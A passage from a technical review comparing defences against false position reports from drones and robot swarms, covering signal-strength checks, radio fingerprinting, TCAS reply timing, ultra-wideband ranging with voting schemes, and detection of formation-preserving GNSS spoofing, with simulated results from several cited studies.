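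Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, use signal strength, because every Remote ID receiver already measures it. Their model of the received strength, in decibels, is

r = β − 10γ · log₁₀(d) + noise,

where d is the distance, β depends mainly on the transmitter's power, and γ describes how quickly the signal fades. Remote ID messages don't include the transmitter's power, so both β and γ are unknown. The test fits a straight line to the strengths at several receivers, plotted against the logarithms of the distances that the reported position implies. If the report is true, only noise separates the points from the line. The test raises an alarm if the remaining differences match the pattern that a shifted position would cause.

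In simulation, six receivers in a ring with a 600-metre radius collected 20 messages over 20 seconds. When the drone reported a position 200 metres from its true one, the test detected the false report 67 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. A simpler method, which estimates the drone's position and measures its distance from the reported one, detected the false report only 1 per cent of the time, even with ten times as many false alarms.

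A bigger lie isn't always easier to detect. If a drone reports a position very far away, that position is nearly the same distance from all six receivers, and the unknown β and γ can account for most of the mismatch. In the worst direction, 20 messages were too few to detect an outward lie reliably, however large it was. Including the transmitter's power in the message would make the evidence nine times as strong in this worst case. The simulation assumed that the attacker transmits at constant power in all directions, and Dickerson and colleagues leave attackers who vary their power to future work.

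Small lies about position are a bigger problem for collision avoidance. In this model, moving a drone from 50 to 55 metres away lowers its signal by about 1 decibel, while random variation has a standard deviation of 3.4 decibels. The evidence grows roughly with the square of the lie's size, so the same six receivers would need around 13 hours of messages to detect a 5-metre lie reliably.

### Locating the hostile drone and avoiding it

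*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026) uses signal strength to find the drone that sent a false position. At least four other drones measure the signal because there are four unknowns, the transmitter's three coordinates and its power. A ground station estimates the hostile drone's position, tracks it with a pair of Kalman filters, and broadcasts a region to avoid. The other drones then plan routes around that region.

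The researchers simulated package deliveries over one square kilometre and compared this method with a planner that trusts every report. They counted a near-collision whenever two drones came within 50 metres of each other. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| Honest drones | Near-collisions with hostile drone: reports trusted | New planner | Error in hostile drone's estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
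| 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 334 m |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 72 m |
| 12 | 1.40 | 0.37 | 57 m |
| 16 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 64 m |

With 16 honest drones, the new planner prevented nearly 90% of near-collisions with the hostile drone. Most near-collisions were between honest drones, though, so the total fell only from 9.0 to 7.0 per run. With four drones, the total rose from 0.27 to 0.30, although the paper's text reports a fall in every scenario.

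The simulation left out reflected signals and lost messages, both common in cities. The researchers also triggered the alert themselves after 5 seconds, so the simulation didn't test detection. The region to avoid had a radius of up to about 88 metres, which is workable for deliveries across a city, but many swarms would fit inside it.

### Many ghosts from one radio

An attacker who invents many fake robots usually sends all their messages from one place. *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) uses this to detect the fakes. A quadrotor spins on the spot and combines measurements from different angles, so that its ordinary Wi-Fi card works like a large directional antenna. It measures how much of each sender's signal arrives from each direction, including reflections from walls, and uses this pattern as the sender's fingerprint. If several robots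 have nearly identical fingerprints, their messages probably come from the same radio.

The researchers tested this method indoors with one quadrotor and up to ten real ground robots. It detected 96 per cent of ghosts whether the attacker was stationary or moving, and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest robots when the attacker was stationary and 6 per cent when it was moving. When the attacker sent each ghost's messages at a different power, the method detected every ghost and again wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest robots. A method based on signal strength detected only 74 per cent of ghosts in that case and flagged 27 per cent of honest robots.

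Reflections helped because they gave two robots in the same direction different fingerprints. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, the quadrotor could separate two senders only if they were at least 3 degrees apart. Open sky is more like the chamber than the room. At 50 metres, 3 degrees is about 2.6 metres, so the method should still expose a scattered group of ghosts. But it would be much weaker against an insider whose single drone reports itself 5 metres farther away than it is, because the signal would still come from the expected direction.

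### Asking for a reply

Airliners use a more direct check. TCAS, their collision-avoidance system, sends a radio interrogation, and the other aircraft's transponder replies 128 microseconds after receiving it. If the reply arrives after a total time t, the other aircraft's distance is

c · (t − 128 microseconds)/2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 195 microseconds therefore puts the aircraft about 10 kilometres away. The system compares this distance, a rough bearing from its antenna and the altitude in the reply with the ADS-B report. If they match, it can follow distant traffic mostly by ADS-B, which reduces the number of interrogations on a crowded frequency. A false ADS-B position alone can't cause an avoidance command, because TCAS relies on its own measurements for near threats.

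An attacker can still forge the replies. To make a false aircraft appear 4 kilometres closer than the attacker's own transmitter, the attacker must send the reply 27 microseconds early. This is possible because the interrogation is short and the normal wait of 128 microseconds leaves enough time. In *On a Collision Course* (2024), Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues demonstrated a radio attack of this kind on certified TCAS equipment. They produced false aircraft that triggered avoidance commands, and calculated that the attack could work from up to 4.2 kilometres away. An attacker who also sent matching ADS-B messages could presumably pass a check that compares those messages with the replies.

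The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged in January 2025 that such attacks need very specific conditions and are unlikely outside a laboratory. The false alerts near Washington occurred two months later, and their cause remains disputed.

Small drones can't simply copy this system. US rules ordinarily bar them from using transponders, so a neighbour would have nothing to interrogate.

### Measuring distances within a swarm

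Swarm designers can build in a similar check with ultra-wideband radio, which uses very short pulses and can measure distance to within about 10 centimetres. Unlike a camera, it is better at catching errors in distance than errors to the side. If a drone 50 metres away reports a position 5 metres too far away, the measured distance differs from the reported one by the full 5 metres. If the reported position is 5 metres off to one side, the difference is only about 25 centimetres.

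With many drones, the distances can also show which drone's reported position is wrong. In *SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025), one drone acts as leader and collects everyone's reported positions and measured distances. For each pair of drones, the leader compares the measured distance with the distance between their reported positions. If the two agree, each drone in the pair gets one vote in its favour, and otherwise each gets one against. A drone with a negative total counts as faulty, and the leader recalculates its position from its distances to the others.

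The method tolerates f faulty drones in a swarm of at least 2f + 1. Suppose 8 drones in a swarm of 17 report positions with the same false shift. Each faulty drone gets 7 votes for and 9 against, while each honest one gets 8 for and 8 against, which is enough to pass. If 9 of the 17 are faulty, each faulty drone gets 8 for and 8 against and passes, while each honest one gets 7 for and 9 against, so the leader would wrongly correct the honest positions.

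In 10,000 simulations of each swarm size, with as many faulty drones as the rule allows, the average error after recovery fell from 19 metres in the smallest swarms to 0.28 metres in the largest. One faulty drone in a swarm of three leaves only two non-faulty drones, and two distances aren't enough to determine a position in three dimensions. This probably explains much of the 19-metre error.

Dev and colleagues assume that the drones' computers work as intended and that only their sensors can be deceived. Their model therefore excludes insiders, and a dishonest leader could announce any result. Bi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations*, do consider insiders, including several who choose false positions near an honest drone to make it look like the liar. Their method first treats both drones in every inconsistent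 pair as suspects. It then adds suspects back to the trusted group, individually or a neighbourhood at a time, and clears those whose reports and distances are consistent with the group.

In simulated swarms of 30, the method identified groups of four to six robots reporting false positions in the examples shown, but it missed a larger share as their number rose. The first step also tolerates mismatches of up to half the maximum ranging distance. With the published settings, that would be 15 metres for a swarm spread over 100 metres, so the first step wouldn't flag a reported position that was off by 5 metres.

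A designer could lower this tolerance, but not below ordinary GNSS error. If each of two drones has a standard error of 2 metres, the distance calculated from their reported positions has a standard error of 2.8 metres. A 5-metre lie is only 1.8 standard errors, almost the same as in the visual check. More accurate ranging wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in the reported positions.

An insider can also falsify the measurement by replying late, which makes its drone appear farther away. A delay of 33 nanoseconds adds 5 metres. If the protocol leaves no time for an early reply, the insider can't appear closer. Three honest drones can then check a fourth that flies within the triangle they form, though a pair of drones can't make this check. Any false position inside the triangle is closer than the true one to at least one of the three, and the insider can't fake that shorter distance.

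### Detecting a shift of the whole swarm

Neither measured distances nor a camera pointed at the neighbours can expose counterfeit satellite signals that move every drone's position by the same amount, because the drones' positions relative to each other don't change. The satellite signals themselves may reveal the counterfeit. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, November 2026) proposed a test that needs no landmarks or other anchors.

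The test targets an attack called GNSS-WASP, which uses a separate transmitter for each satellite, placed a few kilometres from the swarm. A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal reaches the swarm as an almost flat wave. The wave from a nearby transmitter is curved. Compared with a drone in the middle of the swarm, a drone q metres to the side receives it as if it had travelled an extra

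q²/(2d) metres,

where d is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, that is 20 centimetres. The attacker can delay the signal, but the delay is the same for every drone and leaves the curve unchanged.

The drones pool their raw satellite measurements, remove the effects of unknown clocks and delays, and look for this curve. Park and Yoo simulated 16 drones in a formation 90 metres wide, with transmitters 5 kilometres away. They set the false-alarm rate at one in 512 ten-second windows, or about one every 85 minutes. In straight flight, the test detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of windows, depending on where the satellites were. When the formation turned and the receivers measured Doppler shift precisely, it detected the attack in every window. The defence proposed with GNSS-WASP detected the attack in at most 5 per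 cent of windows.

An attacker can't hide the attack by shifting the swarm slowly, because the curve depends on the distance to the transmitters, not on how far they have shifted the swarm. This is an advantage over anchors, which a slow attack can deceive. Placing the transmitters farther away does make the attack harder to detect. In straight flight, the test detected the attack in fewer than half of ten-second windows once the transmitters were more than 3.4 to 5.6 kilometres away, but with a swarm 300 metres wide, that distance rose to at least 42 kilometres.

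If receiver errors persist for several seconds, as they may on real drones, detection in straight flight falls to between 0 and 12 per cent. The swarm would then have to turn regularly to check its signals. The test also can't calculate the swarm's true position, so the swarm still needs anchors for recovery. Park and Yoo haven't yet tried the test with real receivers.

### What a combination gains

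The table compares the checks for each kind of false report, assuming ordinary GNSS accuracy and a sensor that nobody has attacked.

| False report | Authentication | Radio measurements | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost forged by an outsider | Rejects it, after a second with TBRD | Can expose a signal from the wrong place | Can expose it in clear view |
| Large lie by an insider | Accepts it | Can expose it with enough honest receivers | Can expose it in clear view |
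| 5-metre error from an insider or a spoofed receiver | Accepts it | Usually miss it | Usually misses it |
| Same shift for the whole swarm | Accepts it | Distances miss it; satellite signals may expose it | Misses it unless it observes the ground |

The third row is the most serious because Raven's attacks use errors of this size. Adding more checks of the same kind won't fix this as long as each has to tolerate several metres of ordinary GNSS error. The checks also don't always fail independently, because a building can block the view and the radio signal at once.

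Other failures affect only one kind of check. Darkness, fog and painted patterns can make a camera fail but have little effect on ultra-wideband radio. Jamming can block the radio but not the camera, which can also detect an aircraft that transmits nothing.

A radio measurement can therefore restore belief in a true report when the camera fails. In the earlier example, three missed detections reduced belief in a true report from 0.95 to 0.14. Suppose a ranging request to the neighbour then returns the expected distance, which happens 95 per cent of the time for a real drone but 5 per cent of the time for a ghost. Belief rises to 0.75, and the receiver continues to avoid the drone.

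The larger gain comes from combining the camera with ranging, because the camera is weak at measuring distance and ranging is weak at measuring direction. With GNSS corrections accurate to about 5 centimetres, the camera can catch a robot 50 metres away that falsely reports a position 5 metres to the side, and ranging can catch one that misreports its distance by 5 metres.

Even without those corrections, the two measurements together give the neighbour's position relative to the receiver. At 50 metres, one pixel of the example camera covers 5 centimetres, and ranging adds an error of perhaps 10 centimetres. The avoidance software could steer by this measured position and use the report only for drones that are out of view or range. A slightly false report would then have little effect on nearby traffic, because GNSS error would no longer enter the calculation. The camera still has to detect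 the neighbour, and the neighbour has to answer honestly. If an insider delays its replies to appear 5 metres farther away, a single camera can barely detect the difference.
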